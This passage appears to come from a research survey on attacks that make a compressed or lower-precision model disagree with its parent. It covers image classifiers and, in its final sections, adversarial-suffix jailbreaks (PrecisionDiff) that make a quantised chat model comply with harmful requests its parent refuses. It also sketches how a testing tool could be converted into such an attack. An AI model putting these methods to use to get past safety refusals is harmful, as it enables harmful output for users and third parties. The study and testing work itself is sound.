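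Four years after the first of these studies, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, disputed the idea that transfer between bit widths is poor. They attacked ImageNet classifiers at six bit widths, with a perturbation bound of 16, twice DIVA's. These are the shares of images that misled each version of ResNet-18:

| Made on | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
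|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit version | 100.0% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 85.4% |
| 2-bit version | 91.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Every rate is high, but the models fall into two groups. The 8-bit version behaves almost like the 32-bit one, and the versions with 5 bits or fewer behave like one another. A second architecture, ResNet-34, showed the same split. Images made on the 2-bit version fooled the 5-bit version more often than the 32-bit one, by 7.4 points, even though the attack didn't try to avoid fooling the 32-bit version. It may therefore be easier to find an image that fools several low-bit copies but not the parent than one that also fools 8-bit copies. This is a guess, since none of these studies ran a differential attack across copies.

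Yang and colleagues also propose a surrogate for attackers who don't know the target's bit width. They fine-tune one network so that it performs well at several bit widths at once, by minimising the sum of its losses:

min Σ_q Σ_i L( f_q(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f_q is the network rounded to q bits, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the training images with their labels. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, images made this way beat the best earlier attack by 2.6 to 31.1 points on quantised targets and by 4.3 to 20.9 points on full-precision targets. A differential attacker wants to avoid fooling full-precision models. Such an attacker could average the gradients of several copies and subtract the result from the parent's gradient, a small change to DIVA that remains untested.

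The type of attack can matter even more than the bit width. *David and Goliath* made images on a 32-bit CIFAR10 classifier and ran them on its 16-bit and 8-bit versions, which it had produced by rounding after training. These are the accuracies after four of its attacks:

| Attack on the 32-bit model | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
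| C&W, smallest overall change | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| C&W, smallest change to any pixel | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the nearest decision boundary, so its images end up just past the boundary, and rounding often moves them back across it. The attacks that transferred well had moved the images two to three times as far overall. The study attributes poor transfer partly to gradients at right angles, reporting a cosine of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit model and those of each quantised version. Yet AutoAttack, which relies largely on gradients, transferred almost perfectly between the same models. A cosine of 0.00 is also strange for a 16-bit version, whose weights should be nearly identical to the parent's. The value may reflect how the study converted the models back to floating point more than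 it reflects the models themselves.

In DeepFool's row, at least 78.4 − 6.6 = 71.8% of the images misled the 32-bit model but not the 8-bit one. A differential attack needs the opposite result, but this shows how easily a minimal change can make the two models disagree. An attacker with only the copy could find the smallest change that misleads it and hope that the same change doesn't mislead the parent. This needs no surrogate for the parent. None of these papers tests it, and it would be a useful baseline for Hao and colleagues' method. Its images would be fragile, though, for the same reason that DeepFool's were.

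In 2021, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati ran adversarial images on a real phone, an HTC U11, using TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile (*Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*). They made the images on a PC from 3,000 photographs that every model had labelled correctly. Without quantisation, the phone and the PC generally gave similar results. The clearest exception was the Boundary attack with PyTorch, which succeeded 12.5% less often on the phone. Its images sit very close to the decision boundary, so slight numerical differences are more likely to change the result. Quantising the models on the phone made every attack less successful, with median reductions between 2.4% and 23.8% depending on the attack.

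So moving the same model to another device seems to matter much less than rounding it. But the study used only one phone, on the assumption that the result depends on the software library rather than the device. Changing the framework usually changes the rounding too. Hu and colleagues' two tools produced copies of one CIFAR10 model that disagreed with it at very different rates, so an image made for one copy could easily fail on the other.

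### The 2026 attack on microcontrollers

*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test on real hardware. TinyML is machine learning on microcontrollers, the cheap chips in doorbells, sensors and parking monitors. The attacker can feed images to the device and see which label it picks, but not its probabilities or weights.

The attacker sends the device 50,000 images, records the labels and uses them to fine-tune a public full-precision network for 10 epochs. On CIFAR10, this surrogate agreed with the 8-bit target on about 83% of images. The attacker then runs PGD on the surrogate with a bound of 8 and sends the resulting images to the target. On three commercial boards, the queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours by the paper's estimate. The attacker's images came from the dataset used to train the target, which makes the attack easier.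 Someone attacking a commercial doorbell would have to use similar images instead.

The paper appears to contradict itself about full-precision models. It says that the images transfer equally well to 8-bit and 32-bit targets, and also that the attack loses effectiveness at full precision, which it takes as proof of a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Its CIFAR10 results settle the matter. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

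| Attack | 8-bit model | 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD through the surrogate | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square, limit on the overall change | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Square, limit on each pixel | 5.2 | 82.2 |

The surrogate attack does about the same damage to both models. It ranks lower at full precision only because the three other attacks, which search using the model's confidence scores, do far better there. On a second task, deciding whether a picture contains a person, the 8-bit model lost 10.4 points under PGD and the 32-bit model lost 12.1, so again there is no sign that quantised models are especially vulnerable.

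The figures for the rival attacks are also not directly comparable, because Huckelberry and colleagues copied them from *David and Goliath*, whose trained models had somewhat different accuracies and whose attacks changed the images by different amounts. The results do support a narrower but useful conclusion that rounding hampers some searches that work directly on the device, and that a full-precision surrogate avoids the problem.

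An equal effect on both models is the opposite of what a differential attack needs. The paper reports only overall accuracies, 38.0% at 8 bits and 40.2% at 32 bits. Even if both models had received the same images, the 8-bit model alone could have been wrong on anywhere from 2.2% to 40.2% of them. The surrogate is probably too crude to find such images anyway. It disagrees with its target on about one image in six, while the CIFAR10 pairs described earlier disagreed on fewer than one in twenty.

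### Prints, cameras and recompression

In all of these tests the model received exactly the pixels that the attacker had computed. Huckelberry and colleagues bypassed the device's sensor and injected the images digitally, although they mention stickers on licence plates and patterns on clothing. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati saved their images as lossless PNG files so that the phone would receive the same image as the PC. Hao and colleagues loaded finished images onto the test machine.

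None of them printed an image and photographed it, and none tested camera noise, a change of lighting or JPEG recompression. Each of these can alter pixel values by amounts comparable to DIVA's limit of 8. An ordinary attack may survive such a disturbance if the image was far enough past the copy's decision boundary. A differential attack fails if the disturbance pushes the image back to where the copy is right or on to where the parent is also wrong. The large confidence gaps in the pineapple and Cage examples leave room for some disturbance, but nobody has measured how much.

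Recompression could also affect the operator's check. If a phone classifies the raw camera image but uploads a JPEG to the server, the parent receives a different input from the one that misled the copy. JPEG compression may remove enough of the adversarial noise for the parent to answer correctly even after a plain PGD attack, so an attacker might escape notice without any model of the parent.

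## Searching with the models' outputs alone

A developer who checks a compressed copy before release usually has both models but can't see inside the copy. Its integer weights have no gradients, and the software that runs it on a phone returns only the final probabilities. Tian and colleagues explain that TensorFlow Lite and similar libraries discard intermediate values mainly to run faster. A search that needs only outputs can test the model that ships, whereas rebuilding the copy with simulated rounding would mean testing the simulation. The search sends each altered image to both models and uses their outputs to decide what to try next.

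The earliest tools for comparing neural networks looked inside them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) took several independently trained networks for the same task and followed gradients to inputs on which one disagreed with the rest. To avoid finding the same fault repeatedly, the search also aimed to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) compared a network with its quantised version. It kept an altered input whenever it put the network into a new state, as measured by the raw scores or the layer before them.

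### DiffChaser

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a model and its compressed copy have nearly the same decision boundary. An image on which they disagree should therefore lie close to that boundary, where a model is unsure of its answer. The tool searches for such images by minimising the difference between a model's top two raw scores. A tester who sees only probabilities can still calculate this difference from the ratio of the top two probabilities, as for the pineapple image.

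The search is a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best earlier ones:

1. Take an image that both models label correctly, and make 1,000 noisy versions of it.
2. Run the versions through the models, and stop if one of them makes the models disagree.
3. Otherwise, score each version by how close the top two labels are. Half the versions get their scores from the parent and half from the copy.
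4. Keep the best version. Replace each of the others by picking two good versions, exchanging some of their pixels, and setting a few pixels to random values.
5. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

DiffChaser's definition of success is fairly close to that of a differential attack, but either model may be the one that errs. One model must assign the original label while the other assigns a different one, and the altered image must stay within a fixed distance of the original.

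Xie and colleagues tested DiffChaser on two digit classifiers and a CIFAR10 classifier, with 100 starting images for each model and a limit of 120 seconds per image. When they cut all the weights from 32 to 16 bits, DiffChaser found a disagreement from every starting image. DeepXplore found one from 1% to 21% of the images and TensorFuzz from 0% to 40%, depending on the model. Even with only 1% of the weights cut to 16 bits, DiffChaser succeeded on 82% to 95% of the images. The comparison is slightly unfair to DeepXplore, which was built for independently trained networks that differ much more.

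DiffChaser also succeeded on 98% to 100% of starting images with 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies and 90% to 100% with 8-bit CoreML copies. It even found disagreements when the model was converted without quantisation, on 85% to 100% of starting images with CoreML and 4% to 18% with TensorFlow Lite. Xie and colleagues suggest that implementation faults or differences in arithmetic between platforms may be responsible. A tester therefore can't assume that rounding the weights caused a disagreement.

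### Why one model's uncertainty is a poor guide

An image can sit almost exactly on a model's decision boundary without bringing the two models any closer to disagreement. Here are two invented images, both of which both models label "4":

| Image | Parent: "4", "9" | Copy: "4", "9" | Parent's margin | Copy's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

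DiffChaser ranks A above B whichever model it uses, because the top two labels are closer on A. But the two models behave identically on A, so the next change may well push both models over the boundary together. On B, the copy's top label has lost most of its lead over the second, while the parent's confidence is still fairly high. A further change of the same kind would probably change only the copy's answer to "9".

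Hu and colleagues found that a small margin is a good sign of disagreement, which seems to count against this. But their test used equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. Agreements are far more common in ordinary data, so the models may still agree on most images with small margins. Uncertainty narrows the search, but DiffChaser still has to try a great many images to find the few on which the models disagree.

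### DFLARE

DFLARE, the tool that Tian and colleagues published in 2023, measures the difference between the two models directly and alters one image at a time:

1. Start from an image to which both models give the same label.
2. Pick one of six alterations: random pixel changes, two kinds of noise or three kinds of blur. The first pick is random.
3. Apply the alteration to the best image so far, and run the result through both models.
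4. If the labels differ, stop. The image is a triggering input.
5. Otherwise, calculate the new image's fitness. If it is at least as high as the best image's, the new image takes its place.
6. Choose the next alteration, favouring those that have raised the fitness most often, and return to step 3.

The fitness of an image x is

H(x) = |p_f(x) − p_g(x)| / δ + O(x)

Here p_f(x) is the probability the parent assigns to its top label, and p_g(x) is the copy's equivalent. At this stage the two labels are always the same, since the search would otherwise have stopped. The constant δ is 0.001. The novelty bonus O(x) is 0 if the two models' outputs closely match an earlier pair of outputs, and 1 otherwise.

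Suppose the parent gives the best image so far a probability of 0.912 and the copy gives it 0.874. The difference is 0.038, and the search has already recorded these outputs, so the fitness is 38 + 0 = 38. Altering the image changes the probabilities to 0.9016 and 0.8640, a difference of 0.0376. If these outputs are new, the fitness is 37.6 + 1 = 38.6, and the altered image replaces the old one. If they aren't, the fitness is 37.6, and the search discards the altered image. An image with a difference of only 0.030 scores at most 31, even with new outputs, so the search discards it.

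The bonus therefore acts only as a tie-breaker, but when Tian and colleagues removed it, DFLARE's average success rate fell from 100% to 83%. The rate hardly changed on the ten CIFAR10 pairs, but it fell to an average of 66% on the eight digit pairs and 72% on the three ImageNet pairs. On the two digit classifiers taken from DiffChaser, it was only about 40%.

Tian and colleagues say the bonus helps by leading the search to new behaviour in the two models. On digits, there may also be a simpler reason. If both models are almost certain of the label, their top probabilities are both close to 1, and most alterations leave the difference near zero, so the search has no improvement to follow. With the bonus, it can accept an image that doesn't increase the difference and keep altering it until the probabilities start to fall.

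By contrast, the record of past alterations makes little difference to the search. DFLARE ranks the six alterations by the share of past uses in which each raised the fitness. It then proposes one at random and accepts it with probability (5/6)ᵏ, where k is how many places it ranks below the last one used. A proposal three places lower has a 58% chance of being accepted, and DFLARE always accepts one that ranks higher. When Tian and colleagues chose alterations at random, the success rate stayed at 100%, and the search needed only about 5% more queries on average.

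### Results on 21 pairs

Tian and colleagues compared the two tools on 21 pairs of models, with 500 starting images per pair and a limit of 180 seconds per image, and repeated each run five times. DFLARE found a triggering input from every starting image, after 25 queries on average. A query here means running one image through both models. DiffChaser needed about 3,640 queries on average. These are some of the pairs:

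| Parent and dataset | Compression | DFLARE's queries | DiffChaser's queries | DiffChaser's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits (from DiffChaser) | 8-bit | 117.0 | 6,041 | 99.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | Distillation | 3.9 | 2,097 | 99.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | Pruning | 4.7 | 2,146 | 99.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | Quantisation | 10.2 | 1,511 | 74.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Quantisation | 19.2 | 1,702 | 21.1% |
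| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | Quantisation | 34.5 | 2,030 | 12.0% |

Of the three ResNet-20 copies, the quantised one took the most queries to make it disagree with its parent. This fits the earlier finding that pruned copies differ more from their parents than quantised ones do.

DiffChaser's low success rates on ImageNet may be due as much to its population size as to its fitness function. Based on the reported averages, it made 11 or 12 queries a second on these models, or roughly 2,000 in 180 seconds. If it used Xie and colleagues' population of 1,000, it had time for about two generations, which is too few for a genetic algorithm to improve much. Tian and colleagues used its default settings and don't report trying a smaller population. But DFLARE needed so many fewer queries that DiffChaser probably wouldn't have matched it even with a better setting.

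The reported times are harder to trust. On PlainNet-20, another CIFAR10 classifier, DFLARE took 0.47 seconds on average to find an input on which the quantised copy and its parent disagreed, so at most 9.4% of the images can have needed more than 5 seconds. But when Tian and colleagues ran a separate test with a 5-second limit, DFLARE succeeded on only 10.9% of images. The second test used the whole test set instead of 500 images, which is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but a slower or busier machine might. Query counts are a safer basis for comparison because they don't depend on the machine.

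DFLARE also works on speech. Tian and colleagues ran it on two versions of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech-to-text model, changing the speed, pitch, timing and volume of recordings instead of adding noise and blur. It made the quantised copy and its parent transcribe all 500 recordings differently, after six to eight queries on average. A difference of one word counted, such as "assumed" in one transcript and "summed" in the other.

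### What a 100% success rate means

The search could alter every starting image so that the models disagreed, so developers can't assume that disagreements are confined to a few images. But because the search succeeded 100% of the time against every compressed model, its success rate can't show which one is best. Tian and colleagues suggest comparing the number of queries the search needs instead.

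Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, by pruning a different layer in each. The copies' accuracies on CIFAR10 were too similar to choose between them, ranging from 86.24% to 86.37%, against 86.34% for the parent. But finding an input on which a copy disagreed with the parent took far more queries when one of the last layers was pruned than when one of the first was. They would therefore ship a copy with one of the last layers pruned.

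To check this measure, they took three parents and randomly raised or lowered between 10% and 50% of the weights by a tenth. The more weights they changed, the fewer queries DFLARE needed, with a correlation of about −0.97 for each parent. This is good evidence that the number of queries reflects how much the weights changed, though each correlation is based on only five points. It doesn't show that a compressed model will disagree with its parent less often on users' images if DFLARE needs more queries to find a disagreement.

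The 100% figure means much less for an attacker, because the parent doesn't have to be right and the search doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. DFLARE applies each alteration to the result of earlier ones, so blur and noise can build up over dozens of rounds. In the three examples that Tian and colleagues print, only the copy is wrong. It labels a great white shark a marimba in one of them. They don't report how many of the other triggering inputs the parent classified correctly.

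A search limited to small changes could do far worse than DFLARE. In *David and Goliath*, for example, the Square attack barely reduced the 8-bit CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy. DFLARE's changes can be large enough to get past the flat regions that rounding creates, which small changes often can't.

An attacker could easily turn DFLARE into a differential attack. The fitness function would use the probability of the correct label and drop the absolute value, so that only a fall in the copy's confidence relative to the parent's counted. The search would also reject any image outside the perturbation bound and stop only when the copy was wrong and the parent was right. Apart from the novelty bonus, this fitness function is DIVA's loss with c = 1, maximized by trial and error. Tian and colleagues don't test this version, so how well an attacker could do with outputs alone remains unknown.

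### Natural distortions

A triggering input is of little use to a developer if no camera would produce it. For *DiverGet*, Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) therefore searched among distortions that occur in practice. They worked with hyperspectral images, which aircraft and satellites take in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands. With advice from remote-sensing experts, they imitated faults such as dead lines of pixels, stripes and lost bands, and added noise, rotation and zoom.

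Their tool searches over the settings of these distortions, such as the angle of a rotation, so it has far fewer values to choose than if it changed each pixel of a large image. It also discards any image whose peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, is below 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about a tenth of the brightness range. DIVA's bound of 8 out of 255 is much stricter, since it guarantees a ratio of at least 30 decibels.

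Haj Yahmed and colleagues compared two fitness functions. One uses only the models' output probabilities and rises as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The other compares the ranges that each neuron's activity falls into, which requires access to the models' internal values. The first worked better in all four comparisons. On one dataset with plain 8-bit rounding, for example, 22.5% of the images generated with the first function made the models disagree, compared with 9.6% for the second. Using the internal values produced slightly more varied distortions, but a tester who can't see them seems to lose little, at least in this setting.

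With the first fitness function, the tool made the models disagree on altered versions of 41.0% of starting images when it used a particle swarm, a search in which many candidates move toward the best ones found so far. It succeeded on 27.3% with a genetic algorithm, and DiffChaser succeeded on 11.3%. This comparison probably understates what DiffChaser can do. Haj Yahmed and colleagues gave both tools a population of 10 for 25 rounds, or 250 altered images per starting image, whereas Xie and colleagues had used 1,000 in every round. DiffChaser was also limited to bounded noise, while the other tool could rotate the image or drop whole lines.

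Much of the search's advantage over random distortion seems to have come from producing images that passed the quality check. On one pair of models, 24.05% of the search's images made the models disagree, against 1.07% of randomly distorted images. But 75.82% of the search's images passed the check, against only 3.75% of the random ones. Among images that passed, the share that made the models disagree was about 32% for the search and 29% for random distortion. On the other seven pairs, the search's share among passing images was roughly 1.4 to 8 times the random share. These figures for passing images are approximate because they are ratios of medians.

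Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, sought realistic inputs by generating new images instead of altering existing ones. Their tool searches the settings of an image generator, a network trained to produce pictures that resemble real ones, and favors pictures that make the models disagree and that differ from those already found. On eight pairs of models, it found about four times as many inputs that cause disagreement as DRfuzz, an earlier tool that alters existing images. Each pair consisted of different models of similar accuracy, though, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a parent and its compressed copy.

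### CompD

CompD, the tool presented in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), searches by following gradients through both models, although the paper describes it as treating them as black boxes. For quantised copies, it uses a floating-point version with simulated rounding. Because it uses gradients, CompD belongs with DIVA rather than DFLARE.

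Its loss is nearly the same as DIVA's with c = 1, but it uses the parent's current answer instead of the true label, so a developer can use unlabelled images. For pruned copies, the loss includes an extra term that is meant to widen the difference in activation at a neuron that is active in the parent but not in the copy. This term increased the number of useful inputs by only 0.2% to 8.6%.

Li and colleagues took ten steps from each of 5,000 CIFAR10 images, which gave up to 50,000 altered images per pair. They then saved these as picture files before testing them, because converting pixel values to whole numbers can change a prediction. They counted an image only if the alteration changed the copy's answer and left the parent's unchanged:

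| Parent | Pruned copy | Quantised copy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 1,731 | 767 |
| ResNet18 | 1,959 | 554 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,417 | 2,751 |

These are between 1.1% and 5.5% of the altered images. This rate isn't directly comparable with DIVA's success rate of over 90%, because the total includes the image from every step, even the first, where the change may still be too small to have an effect. DIVA's rate counts each starting photograph once and covers only photographs that both models labelled correctly beforehand. A closer equivalent would be the share of the 5,000 starting images that led to at least one success, which Li and colleagues don't report.

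### Do ordinary adversarial images split the models?

Studies differ on how often ordinary adversarial images make the parent and its compressed copy disagree. The more often they do, the less a tester needs a special search. Tian and colleagues argue that they rarely do, because on average only 18.6 of 10,000 adversarial images of handwritten digits caused a disagreement. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite this result as a reason for leaving adversarial inputs out of their study. But PGD, an ordinary attack, fooled the copy and not the parent on 30% to 51% of Hao and colleagues' ImageNet photographs.

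The way the two groups counted can't explain the gap, because Tian and colleagues accepted any disagreement, which should have made their figure higher.

Much of the gap between ImageNet and digits probably existed before any attack. On ordinary images, the ImageNet pairs differed in correctness about 70 to 160 times as often as DiffChaser's two 8-bit digit pairs disagreed. After the attacks, the ImageNet rate was about 160 to 270 times the digit rate. The comparison is rough because Tian and colleagues don't name the three digit classifiers they attacked, but it suggests that attacks increase disagreement on both datasets, from a much lower rate on digits.

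The choice of attack also matters. In what they call a preliminary exploration, Tian and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method and the CW attack, but they don't report the settings. With a large perturbation bound, the single step of the fast gradient sign method can easily move an image past both models' decision boundaries. CW looks for a small change, so it should stop nearer the first boundary, but how near depends on its settings.

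*David and Goliath* reports very different results for two versions of CW. About three-quarters of the images from the version that minimises the overall change were triggering inputs, although it was the parent that erred. The version that minimises the largest change to any pixel misled both models on nearly every image.

The digit result is therefore too narrow to rule out ordinary adversarial images as test inputs. A tester who has the parent's weights can make a batch of these images with an attack that looks for the smallest overall change, run the batch on the integer copy and count the disagreements. This needs no gradients from the copy. However, most of the errors it exposes may be the parent's, so finding images that only the copy gets wrong still requires a search that targets them.

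## Prompts that split a language model from its lower-precision copy

A two-model search also works on language models, but text changes the problem in two ways. First, an image attack can raise a pixel value by 1 out of 255 and get a slightly different result, but a prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is no halfway point between two tokens. The usual attack leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix of extra tokens, which the search improves by swapping tokens. Second, the suffix has no perturbation bound, and anyone who reads the prompt will probably notice it, whereas people generally can't see DIVA's noise.

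Attacks on language models also need a different definition of disagreement. A classifier returns one label, but a chat model returns whole paragraphs, and two versions can word the same answer differently. The attacks published in 2026 therefore compare behaviour, with refusal taking the place of the correct label. They search for a prompt that makes the copy comply with a harmful request while the parent refuses.

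Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. An adversarial suffix is therefore useful mainly against someone else's copy, such as a chatbot that a firm made by testing an open model's refusals and then compressing the model.

### Judging disagreement in generated text

Different wording alone is a poor measure of disagreement between a model and its lower-precision copy. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit formats with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and so involves no random sampling. Across six models, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token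 can alter everything after it.

The two versions of a model often get the same result even when their text differs. On a set of programming problems, the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text for only 26.2%, but their programs both passed or both failed on 97.6%. They agreed less on mathematics questions, where 9 of 100 answers were right in only one format and 10 in only the other, although the accuracies were 27% and 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, which was right 66% of the time, only 2% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

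Mathematics answers are easy to check, but deciding whether a reply complies with a harmful request requires a judge. This can be a program that searches the reply for refusal phrases, which costs the least, a second language model that reads the request and the reply, or a person, which is the slowest option. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand and compared the labels with a model judge's. After weighting, the two agreed on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on which model wrote them. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Many replies had reached a length limit just as they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the judge tended not to.

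A single request that the parent refuses and the copy answers is weak evidence that the copy is less safe overall. Kaya tested three small chat models on requests with the first few words of a compliant reply already filled in, which leaves many replies close to the line between complying and refusing. Compressing the models to 8 bits changed the judge's label on 3.0% to 10.1% of requests, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly.

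### BF16 and FP16

The best-known attack uses the same two formats as Du and colleagues, FP16 and BF16. A floating-point format divides its bits between an exponent, which sets the range of numbers, and a fraction, which sets how closely spaced they are. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7 (*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, 2025). BF16 covers the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number. FP16 covers a smaller range, but its values are eight times closer together. For example, the weight 0.347 becomes about 0.3477 in BF16 and 0.3469 in FP16.

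Such a small difference can change a token when the top two scores are nearly tied. Suppose they are 20.05 and 20.03. Between 16 and 32, BF16's grid points are 0.125 apart, so both scores round to 20.0, and the program must choose by an arbitrary rule, such as position in the list. FP16's grid points are about 0.016 apart there, so the two scores stay distinct. When Du and colleagues gave 100 mathematics questions to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the two formats produced different text on 59. On 30 of those, the top two scores were exactly tied at the point they examined.

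Neither format is a compressed version of the other, since both take 16 bits per number.

### PrecisionDiff

PrecisionDiff, the tool that *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* introduced in April 2026, searches for a suffix to minimize the equally weighted sum of two loss terms. One falls as the copy becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and the other falls as the parent becomes more likely to begin with a refusal. DIVA uses the same idea of holding the parent to the right answer while pushing the copy away from it. Gradients from both versions suggest which tokens to swap, but they only roughly predict the effect of a change as large as a swap. The search therefore has to run candidates through both versions to see which ones lower the loss.

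Both terms concern only the opening of the reply. This is a sensible shortcut because the first few tokens mostly determine whether a chat model refuses. But the search also rewards an agreeable opening whether or not anything harmful follows. The paper's judge has the same limit because it checks for set phrases in the first sentence.

The tests used 50 harmful requests, with a separate suffix for each and up to 500 steps to find it. The first format in each pair plays the parent. These are the shares of requests for which the search found a suffix that only the second version complied with:

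| Model | BF16 and FP16 | BF16 and INT16 | INT16 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

INT16 and INT8 are integer formats with 16 and 8 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 made the versions much easier to split, as expected from the image results. But no pair compares a full-precision parent with a 4-bit copy, which is what phones and laptops usually run. The choice of BF16 as the parent in the first column is also debatable. The paper treats it as the higher-precision format because most developers train in it. However, FP16 has more fraction bits, and Du and colleagues found that its outputs were closer to those of a 32-bit model, so "parent" here means the version that the developer tested.

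PrecisionDiff counts a request as a success if any suffix it tries makes the two versions disagree. DIVA's main success rates count only one finished image per photograph, so a direct comparison of the rates favors PrecisionDiff.

With a limit of 200 steps, the paper also compared PrecisionDiff with a search that uses only the FP16 version:

| Search | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 2% | 0% |
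| Fuzzing (random changes guided by feedback) | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| Gradients from one version | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

With only 50 requests, a rate of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 79%. The gap on Llama-2 is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for the 11-request gap on Vicuna is weaker.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The paper's explanation is that a single-model search moves toward the middle of the region where the model complies, so it passes quickly through the narrow strip where the two versions differ. But the 8% on Llama-2 doesn't show whether the search usually made both versions comply or neither. If it was neither, the single-model search was failing at its own task, and the strip explains little of the gap. PrecisionDiff also carries over part of the direction of its earlier steps, which the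 single-model search doesn't, so the gap may not come only from using the second version. Each PrecisionDiff step took 9.97 seconds, compared with 5.31 for the single-model search, so it got nearly twice the computing time for the same number of steps.

Random sampling, the normal setting for many chatbots, raised Llama-2's rate for BF16 and FP16 from 68% to 90%. Some of that rise may be unrelated to precision, because a model that samples tokens randomly can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, even in the same format. The paper reports that two copies in the same format gave identical outputs, but doesn't specify whether this check included random sampling, so the greedy rates are safer to rely on.

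The paper also ranks types of request by success rate, from 92.9% for cybercrime to 68.2% for illegal substances. The ranking is uncertain because the illegal substances category contains only four requests and three other categories contain three each.

### The reverse direction

The same search can look for prompts that only the BF16 version complies with. These are the results at 200 steps:

| Model | Only FP16 complies | Only BF16 complies |
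|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 72% | 62% |

The paper describes the first direction as consistently easier, but Llama-2 is an exception. It suggests this is because developers train refusals in BF16, so the boundary between refusing and complying fits that format best. This is possible, but the differences are only two to five requests for every model except Mistral.

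The high rates in the second column matter more to a tester. The model's decision boundary seems to differ slightly between the two formats, and neither format is clearly safer, so a firm can't solve the problem by moving its tests from BF16 to FP16.

In the paper's own results with the full 500 steps, Llama-2 had a lower rate than Guanaco for all three pairs of formats. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that Guanaco is harder to split because its developers fine-tuned it with 4-bit quantisation.

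### Where the difference arises

To find out which parts of the network are responsible, the paper recorded every layer's output in both formats as the model chose its first token. For each layer it calculated the average difference d between the two formats, and compared it with D, the largest average difference at any earlier layer:

lift = (d − D) / D

If the largest difference so far is 0.02 and the next layer's is 0.05, the lift is 1.5. The paper calls the 5% of layers with the highest lift critical. In all four models, the peaks were at the input layer, in the parts of the first few attention blocks that determine how strongly one token influences another, and in the final normalisation and output head. The output head turns the last layer's values into a score for every token.

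The measure has some weaknesses. The first layer has no earlier difference to compare with, so D is only the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and almost any difference there gives an enormous lift. The formula also ignores the size of a layer's values, so layers with large outputs will tend to have a high lift. The analysis covers only prompts on which the two versions disagreed, and the same peaks might appear on prompts where they agree.

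Du and colleagues compared ordinary questions where the text diverged with ones where it didn't. The rounding error that built up before the output head was about the same in both groups, but the median margin between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where the text diverged and 5.9 where it didn't. This is the margin condition applied to one token at a time. When Du and colleagues recomputed only the output head in 32 bits at near ties, the number of TinyLlama's 100 mathematics answers with identical text rose from 41 to 63.

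Both studies therefore implicate the output head, and their findings differ mainly on the early layers. Even in Du and colleagues' data, 29 of the 59 diverging answers had margins above the near-tie threshold, and Du and colleagues attribute these to error from earlier in the network. A suffix search might also find prompts on which the early layers matter more than usual. But a high lift alone is a weak basis for choosing which layers to keep at higher precision.

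### One suffix for all requests

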